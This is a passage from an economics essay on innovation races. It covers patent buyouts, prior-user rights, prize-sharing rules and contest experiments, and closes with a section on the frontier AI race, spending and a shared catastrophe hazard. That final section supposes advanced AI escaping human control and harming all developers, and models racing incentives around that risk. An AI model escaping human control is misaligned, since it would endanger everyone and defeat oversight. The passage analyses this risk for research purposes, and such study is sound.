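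Kremer's auction also needs competitors who know roughly what the patent is worth. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2014), in *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts*, assume that only the inventor knows. In their scheme, the government learns the value by watching how sales change as the price changes. A single price isn't enough, because selling 1,000 doses at $10 each doesn't reveal whether the buyers would have paid $11 or $500. Even after a buyout, the government can tax manufacturers to vary the price and learn more. If later sales show that the inventor faked the earlier figures, the government can reduce the payment.

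Galasso and colleagues find that some form of buyout is still useful even when inventors can fake prices at no cost. The best policy then makes the inventor sell more than a monopolist would and adds a cash payment near the end. This result is more favourable to buyouts than the one on unlimited bribes, partly because their model assumes that inventors can't inflate their sales figures with secret purchases.

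A better estimate of an invention's value doesn't solve the problem of racing either. The scheme aims to pay an inventor the full social value. In the entry example that value is 200, and a payment of 200 draws 19 firms.

### Proposals since 1998

Kremer suggested that a private foundation try the auction first and the government then set aside perhaps $100 million if the trial went well. No government or foundation appears to have tried it. The closest large programme is the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, which followed from Kremer's work. Governments and other donors subsidise each dose that manufacturers sell cheaply to developing countries. This avoids having to value a patent, but Chari and colleagues warn that manufacturers could increase orders by secretly buying doses or offering countries discounts on other drugs.

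The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, has proposed using Kremer's method to buy a patent on semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic. Semaglutide competes with tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Mounjaro and Zepbound, so allowing generic copies of only one would reduce the value of the other. Under Kremer's rule, Eli Lilly could ask for a joint draw. In February 2026 Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, asked the US government to authorise generic versions of both drugs. This would treat both companies alike, but it relies on the government's legal power to use patents without their owners' agreement.

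*The Political Economy of Patent Buyouts* examines what happens when several countries could share the cost of a buyout. Once the invention is free to use, a country can benefit without having paid its share, so governments may come into conflict over who should pay.

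## Letting a second inventor share the market

A patent can stop a firm from using something it invented on its own. Shapiro (2005), in *Prior User Rights*, lists the light bulb, the telephone and the integrated circuit among the inventions that two people made independently at about the same time. The law could let both inventors use the invention. Buyers would then have two sellers to choose from, firms would have less to gain from being first, and the government would not have to put a price on the patent.

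### Who may use the invention today

Under an independent-invention defence, a firm sued for infringing a patent could escape liability by proving that it made the invention itself. This would protect a laboratory that finished a few months after the winner. A prior-user right protects only a firm that was already using the invention, usually in secret, before someone else applied for the patent. In Shapiro's model the two rules are equivalent because both firms succeed at the same moment. In a real race, a laboratory that succeeds after the winner has applied gets nothing from a prior-user right.

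Copyright and trade-secret law let independent creators use their own work. In *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, Maurer and Scotchmer (1998) suggest that judges may have treated patents differently because anyone can read a patent, copy the invention and then claim to have made it independently. Maurer and Scotchmer think courts could handle such claims today. Software companies, for example, put engineers in "clean rooms", where monitors make sure they see nothing improper about a rival's product.

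American law has no independent-invention defence for patents, as Vermont (2006) notes in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*. It does have a prior-user right, which Congress extended beyond business methods in 2011. To claim this right under section 273 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, a firm must generally have used the invention commercially in the United States at least a year before the patent application, and must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The right covers only processes and the things used in them, and a firm can transfer it only along with the whole business or product line.

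Lemley (2025), in *Where Are All the Prior Art Users in Patent Cases?*, found only four court decisions on the substance of this right by October 2024, and only one applied it. Lemley thinks the restrictions are the most likely reason for so few cases, since firms use similar rights more often abroad. Britain, France and Germany protect any use that began before the patent's priority date (normally the date of the first application), according to a 2012 American government study that Lemley cites. Germany also counts preparations for use, and France requires only that the firm possessed the invention. But these broader rights don't help a near-rival who finishes after the priority date.

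### What a second seller does to profits and prices

The invention in the earlier example is worth 200 to society if sold at cost. With a single patent owner, the owner earns 100, buyers gain 50 and 50 is lost to high prices. If a second inventor may sell the same product, and each firm chooses its output given what the other produces, each firm earns about 44, buyers gain 89 and the loss from high prices falls to 22. The first inventor's reward falls by more than half, but society gains 28.

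More generally, each of k sellers in this example earns 400/(k + 1)², so three sellers earn 25 each and five earn about 11 each. Firms that expect to share the market will be less eager to join a race. The table shows the earlier entry example, where each firm spends 10 on research, but now every firm that eventually succeeds may sell the product.

| Rule | Firms that enter | Total spending | Winner's expected profit on the day it wins | Net benefit to society |
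|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive patent | 9 | 90 | 100 | 52 |
| All successful firms may sell | 5 | 50 | 28 | 119 |

Sharing the market removes four firms from the race and lowers prices. The cash prize of 35 would do even better, with a net benefit of 141, but sharing the market doesn't require anyone to estimate the invention's value or the cost of research.

Maurer and Scotchmer use a simpler race, in which every firm that pays for the research succeeds and all the firms finish together, so additional firms only add cost. They prove that the defence never brings more firms into such a race, because competing sellers always earn less in total than a monopolist would. If two sellers would drive the price down to cost, only one firm enters and no research is duplicated.

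### How the threat of duplication lowers prices

The defence could also lower prices when only one firm has the invention. Suppose many other firms could independently develop the same product. A second seller would earn 44, so one of them will duplicate the research if doing so costs less than that. The patent holder can prevent this by licensing the invention to a competitor first. The additional seller lowers the price, so a firm that duplicated the research could no longer recover its costs. The patent holder collects the licensee's profit through a fixed fee and a royalty on each unit.

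Maurer and Scotchmer's formulas give these results for the same invention:

| Cost of duplicating the research | Licences | Patent holder's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 1 | 93 | 81 |
| 20 | 2 | 81 | 104 |
| 10 | 4 | 60 | 133 |

Nobody duplicates the research in any of these cases. When duplication costs 30, the patent holder gives up only 7 and buyers gain 31. A monopolist loses little profit from a modest price cut because it sells more units. Buyers gain more because every existing customer pays less.

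If the original research cost about as much as duplicating it, the patent holder still makes a profit. In the last row, the holder could have spent up to 60 on research without losing money, even though a rival could duplicate the work for 10. But if the original research cost 80, nobody would have done it. Maurer and Scotchmer (2002), in the published version of their article, therefore limit their claim to industries where independent invention is not too much cheaper than the original research. The defence must exclude copying for the same reason, since copying is usually far cheaper.

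Sometimes merely learning that an invention works makes it much easier to repeat. Maurer and Scotchmer mention the atomic bomb, and the transistor may have been another case. They argue that such cases are rare. Usually nobody doubts that a product is possible, and the difficult part is avoiding dead ends, so knowing that a rival has succeeded helps little.

The licensing argument also depends on there being many potential rivals. In *The independent invention defence in a Cournot duopoly model*, Ottoz and Cugno consider a patent holder facing only one firm that could duplicate its work. The two firms may agree on a licence that keeps prices high, since no third firm threatens them.

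### Longer patents with more than one owner

de Meza, La Manna and McLeod (1989), in *The case for permissive patents*, propose giving rewards to late finishers as well as the winner. La Manna, in *Patents, Market Structure, and Welfare*, describes a way to do it. The patent office would keep every application secret until it was ready to award the first patent on an invention. It would then give a patent to everyone who had applied by that date. In the 1980s this would have left the register open for more than two years.

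La Manna's example of near-rivals is alpha-interferon, a protein that Biogen patented in Europe in 1980. Genentech patented a slightly different version in the United States a few months later, almost certainly without copying. An open register could have accommodated both.

Sharing a patent lowers the reward for research, but a longer patent can restore it. Suppose that the 100 in the example is a monopolist's annual profit, and ignore discounting. An eight-year exclusive patent earns 800, while society loses 50 a year to high prices, or 400 in total. Two firms sharing the rights earn a combined 89 a year, or about 800 over nine years. Society then loses only 22 a year, or about 200 in total, which is half the loss under the exclusive patent.

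Shapiro proves this more generally for two firms that each choose their research spending and may fail to invent. If the patent's length is already optimal, prior-user rights benefit society whenever a monopoly causes more deadweight loss per unit of profit than two competing sellers do. In the example, this ratio is 0.5 for a monopoly and 0.25 for two sellers.

La Manna found that the advantage of sharing is less certain when a longer patent would be useless, for instance because newer technology will soon replace the product. If each laboratory also has only a small chance of success, an exclusive patent can be better because it attracts more laboratories, making it more likely that at least one will succeed.

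Shared rights may also encourage firms to try different approaches. In the earlier example, two laboratories choose between a standard approach and an independent alternative. Suppose the alternative's chance of working is 32% instead of 30%. With an exclusive patent worth 100, a laboratory expects 25 if both use the standard approach and 24 if it alone switches. With shared rights, it expects 22.2 if both use the standard approach and 23.1 if it alone switches, because succeeding alone is now worth much more than succeeding together. One laboratory therefore switches, and society's chance of getting the invention rises from 50% to 66%. Shapiro warns that very fierce competition can lead firms to choose unusual projects with too little chance of success.

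Shapiro also argues that shared rights reduce rewards mainly for inventions that were easy to make relative to their value. These are the inventions that several firms are most likely to make at once and that an ordinary patent is most likely to over-reward. A patent buyout with a fixed markup applies the same markup to easy and hard inventions.

### When each firm waits for another to go first

A firm that may share the market after losing has less reason to hurry. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, argue that this can turn a race into a waiting game. Sharing can also encourage firms to spend money repeating an invention that already exists. In their model, which allows for both effects, winner-take-all is better in a broad set of cases, especially in highly innovative industries.

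Two firms could each wait for the other to develop a product first. Suppose the first must spend 30, while the second can then develop the product independently for 20 because it has seen that the product works and sells. Both can develop it quickly. If each earns 44 from sales, the first ends up with 14 and the second with 24, so each would prefer the other to go first. At a discount rate of 5%, the equilibrium in which both use the same strategy delays the product by almost seven years on average. With an exclusive patent, the first firm would make 70 and the second nothing, so neither would wait.

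Duplication can be wasteful even when it brings competition. The second firm will develop the product if doing so costs less than 44, but the added competition is worth only 28 to society. If duplication costs 35, the firm profits and society is 7 worse off.

Licensing could solve both problems. In the waiting example, the first firm could offer a licence for just under 20, and the second would accept because this is cheaper than doing the research. The first firm would then make about 34 and the second 24, so going first would pay better. But the two firms have to agree on a price, and the first has to show what it is selling without revealing enough for the second to use it without a licence.

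The rule could also discourage waiting by excluding latecomers. Vermont would give the defence only to a firm that made the invention before receiving notice that someone else had made it. A firm that waited for a rival to succeed would usually be too late to qualify. La Manna's register has a similar effect once it closes. However, such limits also remove the threat of later duplication that makes Maurer and Scotchmer's patent holder lower its price. They therefore keep the benefits for firms that were already racing but lose most of the benefit when only one firm was doing the research.

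Even without waiting, the firm that finishes second can now earn a profit. Franzoni and Denicolò (2011), in *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently*, call this profit a "consolation prize" and argue that the usual comparison of lost value with profit must account for it. In the entry example with two firms, sharing reduces their combined expected profit, measured on the day of the first success, only from 100 to 93. The winner can expect 63 of this and the loser 30, so the gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 33 and each firm has much less reason to try to finish first.

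A smaller gap cuts waste if the firms were rushing too much, but it may delay slow, difficult research that was already getting too little effort. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that their model can't address this, because it fixes the cost of research and leaves out its timing. They accept that the defence could slow innovation if larger rewards bring faster invention.

In a later article, *Weak Intellectual Property Rights, Research Spillovers, and the Incentive to Innovate*, Franzoni and Denicolò (2012) find that exclusive rights are preferable when rivals would compete only weakly, research spending is large and firms learn little from one another's work. Weak competition hardly lowers prices, so buyers gain little in return for the inventor's loss. In *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel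 (2019) connect the choice to demand. In their model, firms wait for one another when demand is growing fast and is hard to predict. When demand grows more slowly and steadily, and firms would otherwise imitate too much, the law should make imitation expensive enough to start a race, sometimes a winner-take-all one.

A defence could also change how firms handle information. Shapiro regards secrecy as the main drawback of prior-user rights, since a firm that can safely keep using an invention has less need to publish it in a patent. Merges (2014) fears that firms would keep their researchers away from outside ideas to prove they had copied nothing, as some already do under copyright law. But current patent law may have a similar effect. Shapiro notes that some companies tell engineers not to read patents because knowingly infringing one can increase the penalty.

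### The independent inventor's claim

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, supports independent inventors on the basis of property rights. He accepts that people can come to own unowned things only if this doesn't make others worse off by taking away their freedom to use them. A patent on something that nobody else would have invented takes nothing from other people. But an independent inventor would have had the invention anyway, so a patent that forbids its use leaves the inventor worse off than if the patent holder had never existed.

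In a passage quoted in C4SIF's *Nozick on Intellectual Property* (2026), Nozick therefore concludes that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their inventions, though they may have to prove that they worked independently. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the rule affects research, so the possibility of a waiting game doesn't refute it. But it covers only people who have made the invention. It excludes a firm that stopped work when it heard of a rival's success, even if the firm would have finished a month later.

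The argument also doesn't justify giving a near-rival any of the winner's income. In the example with two sellers, the second inventor earns 44 from its own customers. The winner earns less because of the competition but owes the second inventor nothing. If competition drove the price down to cost, the second inventor would still have the right to use the invention but would earn no profit from it. A rule that divides a fixed sum of money among the contestants would need a different justification.

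## Splitting one reward among several contestants

One reason to divide a fixed reward is that contestants should spend less on trying to win when they have less to lose by being beaten. How much less they spend depends on how the reward is divided. Equal sharing pays every recognised contestant the same amount, regardless of the order in which they finish. Under proportional sharing, each contestant's share of the money equals its share of measured output. A sponsor can also offer ranked prizes, such as one for first place and a smaller one for second.

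### What the last contestant gets

The table shows what three identical rivals spend when the sponsor has 100 to give away. The middle column covers the standard contest, and the right-hand column covers a contest in which the biggest spender always wins.

| How the sponsor divides 100 | Total spending if chances follow spending | Total spending if the biggest spender always wins |
|---|---|---|
| All to the winner | 67 | 100 |
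| In proportion to spending | 67 | 67 |
| 50 each to first and second | 42 | 100 |
| 20 to each rival and 40 more to the winner | 27 | 40 |
| A third to each rival | 0 | 0 |

Splitting a reward in proportion to spending does not reduce total spending compared with the standard contest, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. A rival that had a one-in-three chance of winning 100 now gets about 33 for certain, and another unit of spending still adds the same amount to its expected reward, so the only change is that the risk is gone. Proportional rewards do reduce spending if they replace a contest that the biggest spender always wins.

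Equal shares reduce spending because each contestant gets 20 however much it spends, so the three compete only for the remaining 40. In the standard contest, together they spend two-thirds of that 40. If the sponsor shared the whole 100 equally, none of them would have a reason to spend anything, which is good if the contest is pure lobbying but bad if the sponsor wants an invention.

A second prize is a less reliable way to reduce spending. When the biggest spender always wins, rivals offered 50 for first and 50 for second spend as much to avoid coming last as they would have spent to win a single prize of 100. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find the same in their search contests, where only the average prize and the last-place prize affect behaviour. In the standard contest, however, a single prize draws the most effort, so using part of it for a second prize lowers spending. *From Monopoly to Competition*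 (2021) credits this result to a 1998 paper by Clark and Riis.

Spending too little in a research race also does harm, because it delays the invention. In the square-root version of Loury's race, the two firms would do best to spend 5 each. The sponsor could pay the loser part of the prize of 100 on the day the winner succeeds.

| Winner's share and loser's share | Each firm spends | Net benefit if the invention is worth 100 | Net benefit if it is worth 200 |
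|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 12.0 | 57 | 137 |
| 64 and 36 | 5.0 | 63 | 136 |
| 50 and 50 | 2.8 | 61 | 128 |

The best share for the winner in the first case is (h + r)/(2h + r), where h is each firm's discovery rate at the best budget and r is the discount rate. Equal shares make both firms do too little research, because each pays for all of its own research but collects only half the benefit. Equal sharing still beats winner-take-all if the invention is worth only what the sponsor pays for it. If the invention is worth twice as much, the extra spending under winner-take-all is useful, and equal sharing is the worst of the three.

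### Who may share

These savings depend on a fixed number of rivals. Suppose instead that anyone may join the standard contest for a fixed cost of 5.

| How the sponsor divides 100 | Rivals that join | Joining costs | Spending to win | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the winner | 4 | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| 60 shared equally and 40 more to the winner | 12 | 60 | 37 | 97 |
| 100 shared equally | 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

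A fifth rival would lose 1 by joining the winner-take-all contest. Under the second rule, the guaranteed share attracts newcomers until there are twelve rivals, and each newcomer takes part of the 60 from the others. The rivals no longer compete much over who wins, but they use up nearly the whole 100 by entering.

Equal sharing also doesn't relieve crowding in a race where every entrant does a fixed amount of research. Nine identical firms in a winner-take-all race each expect a ninth of the prize, which is what equal sharing would pay them. This is why the crowding Hopenhayn and Squintani describe occurs in their model under both rules.

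If the sponsor admits only three rivals, sharing cuts their total cost, including fixed costs, from 82 under winner-take-all to 42 under the rule that shares 60. But it also raises the value of a place in the contest from 6 to 19, so outsiders have three times as much to gain from lobbying for one. The sponsor could sell the places, as in a race with limited entry, and get back most of what it pays out.

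It would also have to check that members do some work. In the earlier entry example, two firms that share a prize of 100 equally each expect a net gain of 30 if both do the research. If one of them secretly does nothing, its expected gain rises to 33, because it saves its research budget of 10 and the other firm will probably succeed eventually. A small bonus for winning is enough to keep both firms working, as long as the winner gets more than 55 and the loser less than 45.

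Equal shares also encourage false entries. If three firms share 60 and one of them registers a subsidiary as a fourth contestant, it collects 30 instead of 20. It would gain nothing under a proportional reward, since splitting a firm in two doesn't change its total output. But a proportional reward gives contestants a reason to inflate whatever the sponsor measures, as Krueger's importers did with factory capacity.

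### When several prizes draw more effort

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition, and suggested a ratio of three to one. He didn't say what the prizes were meant to achieve. Most later economists have assumed that the sponsor wants as much effort as possible. That goal suits a teacher or a sales manager, but society wants nearly the opposite from firms that are duplicating one another's research.

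*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) models contestants who differ in ability and know only their own. The contestant who makes the most effort comes first, but all of them bear the cost of their effort, win or lose. A single prize draws the most total effort if each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less. If each extra unit costs more, several prizes may draw more effort than one.

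A larger first prize mainly motivates the most able contestants. A second prize makes them work slightly less, because losing is no longer so bad, but it gives people of middling ability something they might win. When each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, the most able are already working so hard that more money adds little effort, and the effort gained from the middle can exceed the effort lost at the top. Moldovanu and Sela give the example of an exam in which the top student gets an A and everyone else fails, so most students wouldn't bother to study. They also point out that their formulas could help a sponsor that wants to reduce effort, such as a government that wants less lobbying.

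*The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) confirms that a single prize produces the most effort in a broader range of cases where extra effort doesn't get harder. But if extra effort does get harder and contestants are identical, the sponsor gets the most effort by giving everyone but the last the same prize. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026) shows that this rule is also a safe choice for a sponsor that doesn't know exactly how hard effort is for contestants. If contestants hate losing enough, the last one should get something too, though even then some people will stay out.

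Some kinds of luck can also make it better to split the reward. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) study contests in which each result is the sum of effort and luck, and again look for the prizes that produce the most total effort. One prize is best when luck follows an ordinary distribution such as the bell curve, but several prizes are better when luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results are far better than the rest.

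For example, suppose three rivals work equally hard and the chance of a luck score above x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The best score then averages 3.2, the middle one 1.6 and the worst 1.2. The leader is usually too far ahead for a little more effort to make a difference, while the other two are close together. Paying 50 each to first and second therefore makes a little extra effort 25% more rewarding than paying 100 to the first alone. Sales of books and software often follow a pattern like this.

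Contestants can sometimes choose how much luck is involved, for instance by trying an unusual design. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023), they can add any fair gamble to their results, and no division of the money then draws more average effort than a single prize. If extra effort gets steadily more expensive, the division doesn't affect effort, provided the last contestant gets nothing. Everyone works at the same steady level and gambles on the result. The gambles also reduce waste. If doubling effort quadruples its cost, contestants use up half the prize, whereas without the gambles they would use up all of it.

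### Sharing the prize and hiding the results

The models in the last section assume that the invention can be made. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) drops that assumption and analyzes which rules give the best chance that at least one contestant succeeds. In the model, the sponsor decides how to divide the prize and when to tell contestants about one another's results.

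Suppose two laboratories can each make two attempts at an invention, at $6 an attempt, for a prize of $40. There is an 80% chance that the invention is possible, and if it is, each attempt has a 75% chance of working. If the first laboratory to succeed takes the prize and the sponsor announces every result, both try once. If both fail, they now see only a 20% chance that the invention is possible. A second attempt is then worth only $3.75, so both stop.

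Now suppose the sponsor announces nothing until the end and splits the prize equally among all who succeed. A laboratory that has failed once doesn't know how its rival did. There is a 37.5% chance that the rival succeeded, in which case the invention is certainly possible and half the prize is still available. A second attempt is now worth $7.97, so the laboratory makes it. Secrecy without sharing would weaken the incentive to try again, because a rival's success would leave no prize to win, and the second attempt would be worth only $2.34. Sharing without secrecy wouldn't help after both laboratories had failed, and if one had succeeded, it would reward the other for duplicating the invention.

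Hidden sharing raises the chance of getting the invention from 75% to almost 80%. It also raises expected research costs from $12 to $16.80, partly because some laboratories try again after their rival has already succeeded. Society gains only if the invention is worth more than about $102, or two and a half times the prize. Halac and colleagues mainly maximise the chance of success, not welfare. But they note that hidden sharing can also be the better rule for a sponsor that counts the contestants' costs, if the invention is worth more than the largest prize the sponsor can offer.

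Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested these rules on 56 students in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, using the same prize, cost and 80% chance. The students drew poker chips from a bag, and a green chip counted as a success. At a 75% success rate, students who had failed were about 60 percentage points more likely to try again under hidden sharing than after two announced failures under winner-take-all. Hidden sharing drew at least as many second attempts at the other four success rates, including one where theory favoured winner-take-all. When the sponsor announced results and shared the prize, many students paid for another attempt after someone else had already succeeded.

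### Experiments with shared prizes

In theory, contestants spend the same amount under a proportional reward as in the standard contest. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, found that they spent less under the proportional reward in an experiment. The experiment paired 144 students at random for 20 rounds under each of three rules, with 100 tokens at stake in each round. Each additional unit of effort cost more than the last, and a student's score was their effort multiplied by a random number.

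At the lower of the two luck levels, the predicted payoffs imply that each pair would spend 24 of the 100 tokens, whether a lottery decided the winner or the pair split the tokens in proportion to their scores. Pairs spent about 61 under the lottery and 46 under the proportional split. The split therefore cut spending by about a quarter, but students still spent nearly twice the predicted amount. When the higher score always won, pairs spent 87, less than the predicted 100.

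Some students liked winning for its own sake. In a separate round with a prize of zero, almost 60% of students paid something to win, and the heaviest spenders in that round also spent more in the others. Cautious students spent less under all three rules. Companies may behave differently, but the results suggest that removing risk can reduce spending more than the standard model predicts.

Splitting the reward, however, encourages more people to enter. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, asked 69 students to add up two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes at a time. They could take $0.40 for each correct answer or compete for $20 against the recorded scores of three earlier students, whose ability they could see beforehand. Students entered 62% of the contests with a proportional reward and 41% of those with a single winner.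 The gap was largest when one opponent was outstanding, with 51% entering the proportional contest and only 7% the winner-take-all one.

Entrants worked equally well under both rules, so the extra entrants under the proportional reward raised the number of correct answers in the contests by 40%. Most of that increase was work that students would otherwise have done at the ordinary rate. Including the answers of students who didn't enter, the total was 2,580 under the proportional reward and 2,517 under winner-take-all. Extra entrants would help a sponsor that wants to draw people into a neglected field, but they would add to the waste in a race that already has too many, especially since more than a third of all decisions to enter under the two rules were mistakes that lowered the student's expected earnings.

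Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, studied people who had to invent something, unlike the participants in the other two experiments. They used a 54-hour software contest in Mexico, run with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher. The 184 people who signed up, half of them in teams, had to design a way for small clinics and laboratories to get good medical equipment. The organisers randomly assigned them to compete either for one prize of $15,000 or for ten prizes totalling the same amount, from $6,000 for first place down to $600.

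About a third of contestants submitted something under each rule. Judges ranked the single-prize group's entries almost 25% higher for novelty. They also ranked them about 15% higher overall, but that difference could easily have been chance, and there were no clear differences in the other qualities they scored, such as ease of use. A large first prize probably encouraged people to take risks, as it does in several of the models. The contestants, including the one who won the $15,000, preferred the ten prizes.

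The experiment had only 42 entries, so the result on novelty needs to be replicated. It also didn't measure how much time people spent, so it can't show which rule gave better value. It does suggest that sharing a reward has a drawback that models of total effort leave out, since ten safe designs may be worth less than one original design.

### Paying by the dose or by the health gain

A sponsor can pay in proportion to results only if it can measure them on a scale, as it can with crop yields but not with the proof of a theorem. Cason and colleagues mention that American poultry processors pay farmers partly according to how well they do compared with other farmers. In medicine, one large programme pays by quantity, and one well-known proposal would pay by benefit.

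The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a common cause of pneumonia, split one fund among manufacturers in proportion to the doses they agreed to supply. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to manufacturers that would supply poor countries, with a target of 200 million doses a year. A company that committed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15% of the target, could earn 15% of the fund, which was $225 million. The donors paid this as a supplement of $3.50 on each of the early doses. The company also received an ordinary price of up to $3.50 a dose. GSK and Pfizer signed up on these terms in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020.

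Each company's payment depended on its share of the target, not its share of what all the companies supplied, so this is not quite a proportional reward. Until the money ran out, one company's doses did not reduce another's payment, so the companies had no reason to spend money just to increase their share. A later manufacturer could still earn its part of the fund if any money was left. But GSK and Pfizer had almost finished their vaccines before the programme began, so it is better evidence about expanding production than about starting research.

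The donors had to count doses and check that each vaccine met a minimum medical standard. Both are fairly easy, but doses that spoil in a warehouse count as much as doses given to children. Chari and colleagues warned that manufacturers could also arrange for countries to order more than they need. Making countries pay part of the price gives them a reason to order only what they will use. A payment per dose also gives a company little reason to make its vaccine much better than the standard requires, unless buyers can choose between suppliers.

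The Health Impact Fund, which Aidan Hollis and Thomas Pogge proposed in 2008, would divide a fixed annual sum among registered new medicines in proportion to the health gained from each. A company could register a medicine and receive payments for ten years if it agreed to sell the medicine everywhere for about what it costs to make. Hollis and Pogge suggested starting with about $6 billion a year and measuring health in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year of life in full health.

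Suppose the registered medicines together produce 20 million of these units a year. Each unit then earns $300, and a medicine that produces 2 million earns $600 million. If a new medicine adds another 4 million, the payment per unit drops to $250 and the older medicine's income to $500 million. The newcomer's $1 billion comes entirely from the others, as it would in any contest for a fixed sum, but unlike in a lobbying contest, patients gain 4 million years of healthy life. If companies expect high profits, more of them will register, which lowers the payment per unit without anyone setting a price.

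Measuring health gains is much harder than counting doses. The fund would need to know who took each medicine, whether they took it properly and how they would have fared without it. A company could exaggerate its trial results, sell to patients who hardly benefit, or claim credit for improvements due to better clinics. Even honest assessors would often disagree widely, and with $300 at stake for each unit, companies would spend heavily on experts to argue their case.

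The choice of comparison matters most when two companies finish at nearly the same time. Suppose they launch equally good medicines six months apart and each treats half the patients. If the fund compares each medicine with the best treatment available on the day of its launch, the second company earns almost nothing, and the race is again winner-take-all. If the fund compares both with the older treatment they replaced, it pays each company for the patients its medicine treats, and the six-month gap makes little difference.

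## How the frontier AI race differs from a patent race

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also spend heavily to get ahead of rivals doing similar work, but no patent ends their race. When one releases a better model, the others can keep building and selling models that do the same things, so the prize is a period of market leadership that may be short.

In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to lead an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. By 17 November, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that the two companies were roughly tied. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by 6–7 months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By Thompson and Kuhn's 18-month standard for patent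 races, the developers of these models are near-rivals too.

Followers this close have little reason to give up, so frontier AI seems to meet at least one of Deng and colleagues' two conditions for near-full dissipation, that a laggard can always hope to reverse the lead. But a developer that falls behind keeps more than the loser in Loury's model. It has paying customers during the race and can apply what it has learned to its next model, so it should be willing to spend less just to be first.

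### What the spending buys

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast for 2026 at $720–740 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) estimates the year's total at nearly three times the level of two years ago.

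This money pays largely for data centres, and customers need computing power whichever developer leads, so most of it is not the cost of a race to build the best model. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A data centre also keeps its value if its owner falls behind. For example, SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Because AI chips are scarce, part of their price is extra profit for the chip makers, which is a transfer, like the rent that Posner's scarce specialists collect.

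The developers' budgets are a better place to look for duplication. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These sums also include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI separates that cost from research and training for Anthropic in 2025, using figures from near the end of the year. Of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, $4.1 billion went to computing for research and training, and $2.7 billion to computing for serving customers.

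Only the spending on research and training could be duplication of the kind seen in a patent race. At the three companies Epoch AI examined (OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax), final training runs are a small part of this spending. Much of the rest goes on experiments, and developers that keep their results secret may repeat one another's failures. If five developers each spent $4 billion to learn exactly the same things, $16 billion of the $20 billion would be duplication, minus the value of having the results sooner. Actual developers' research overlaps only partly, and their accounts don't show by how much.

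### A disaster that harms the winner too

A frontier AI race may also pose a danger that patent races don't. If advanced AI escapes human control, it could harm its developer and all the developer's rivals. Economists represent this danger as a catastrophe hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that harms all competitors.

Suppose two developers are racing to build an advanced system. The first to finish earns 100 if all goes well, but there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each loses 150. Finishing first is then worth −25 on average, and finishing second is worth −75. Both would be better off if nobody built the system, yet each gains 50 by finishing first instead of second. A developer loses the same amount whoever causes the disaster, so that loss cancels out, and the gain would still be 50 if the disaster were ten times worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic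 Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about when developers deploy their systems, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter them from racing.

In this example, the chance of disaster does not depend on how fast the developers work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets it vary with speed. In the paper, three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

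Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a developer that moves slowly knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each new level of capability. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. But a slower developer also spends more months at each level, and a dangerous model can cause a disaster even if nobody is improving it. In Gan's main case, the added safety knowledge reduces the risk more than the extra months increase it, so going slower is safer.

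Let p be a developer's chance of winning the prize V, and B what its business will be worth whether or not it wins. T is the time it takes to finish, r is the discount rate and H is the total hazard that builds up from all three developers' work. Its payoff is:

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Vp + B)

The first term is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which would wipe out all three businesses. The second is discounting. The last is what the developer can expect to own if everyone survives.

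Finishing early helps a developer win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5. With two rivals who are level with each other, this raises its chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

### The price of a month's delay

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each developer's business is worth 33 without it. The prize is then half of the 200 at stake, as in Gan's main case, and each developer expects to own 67 if there is no catastrophe.

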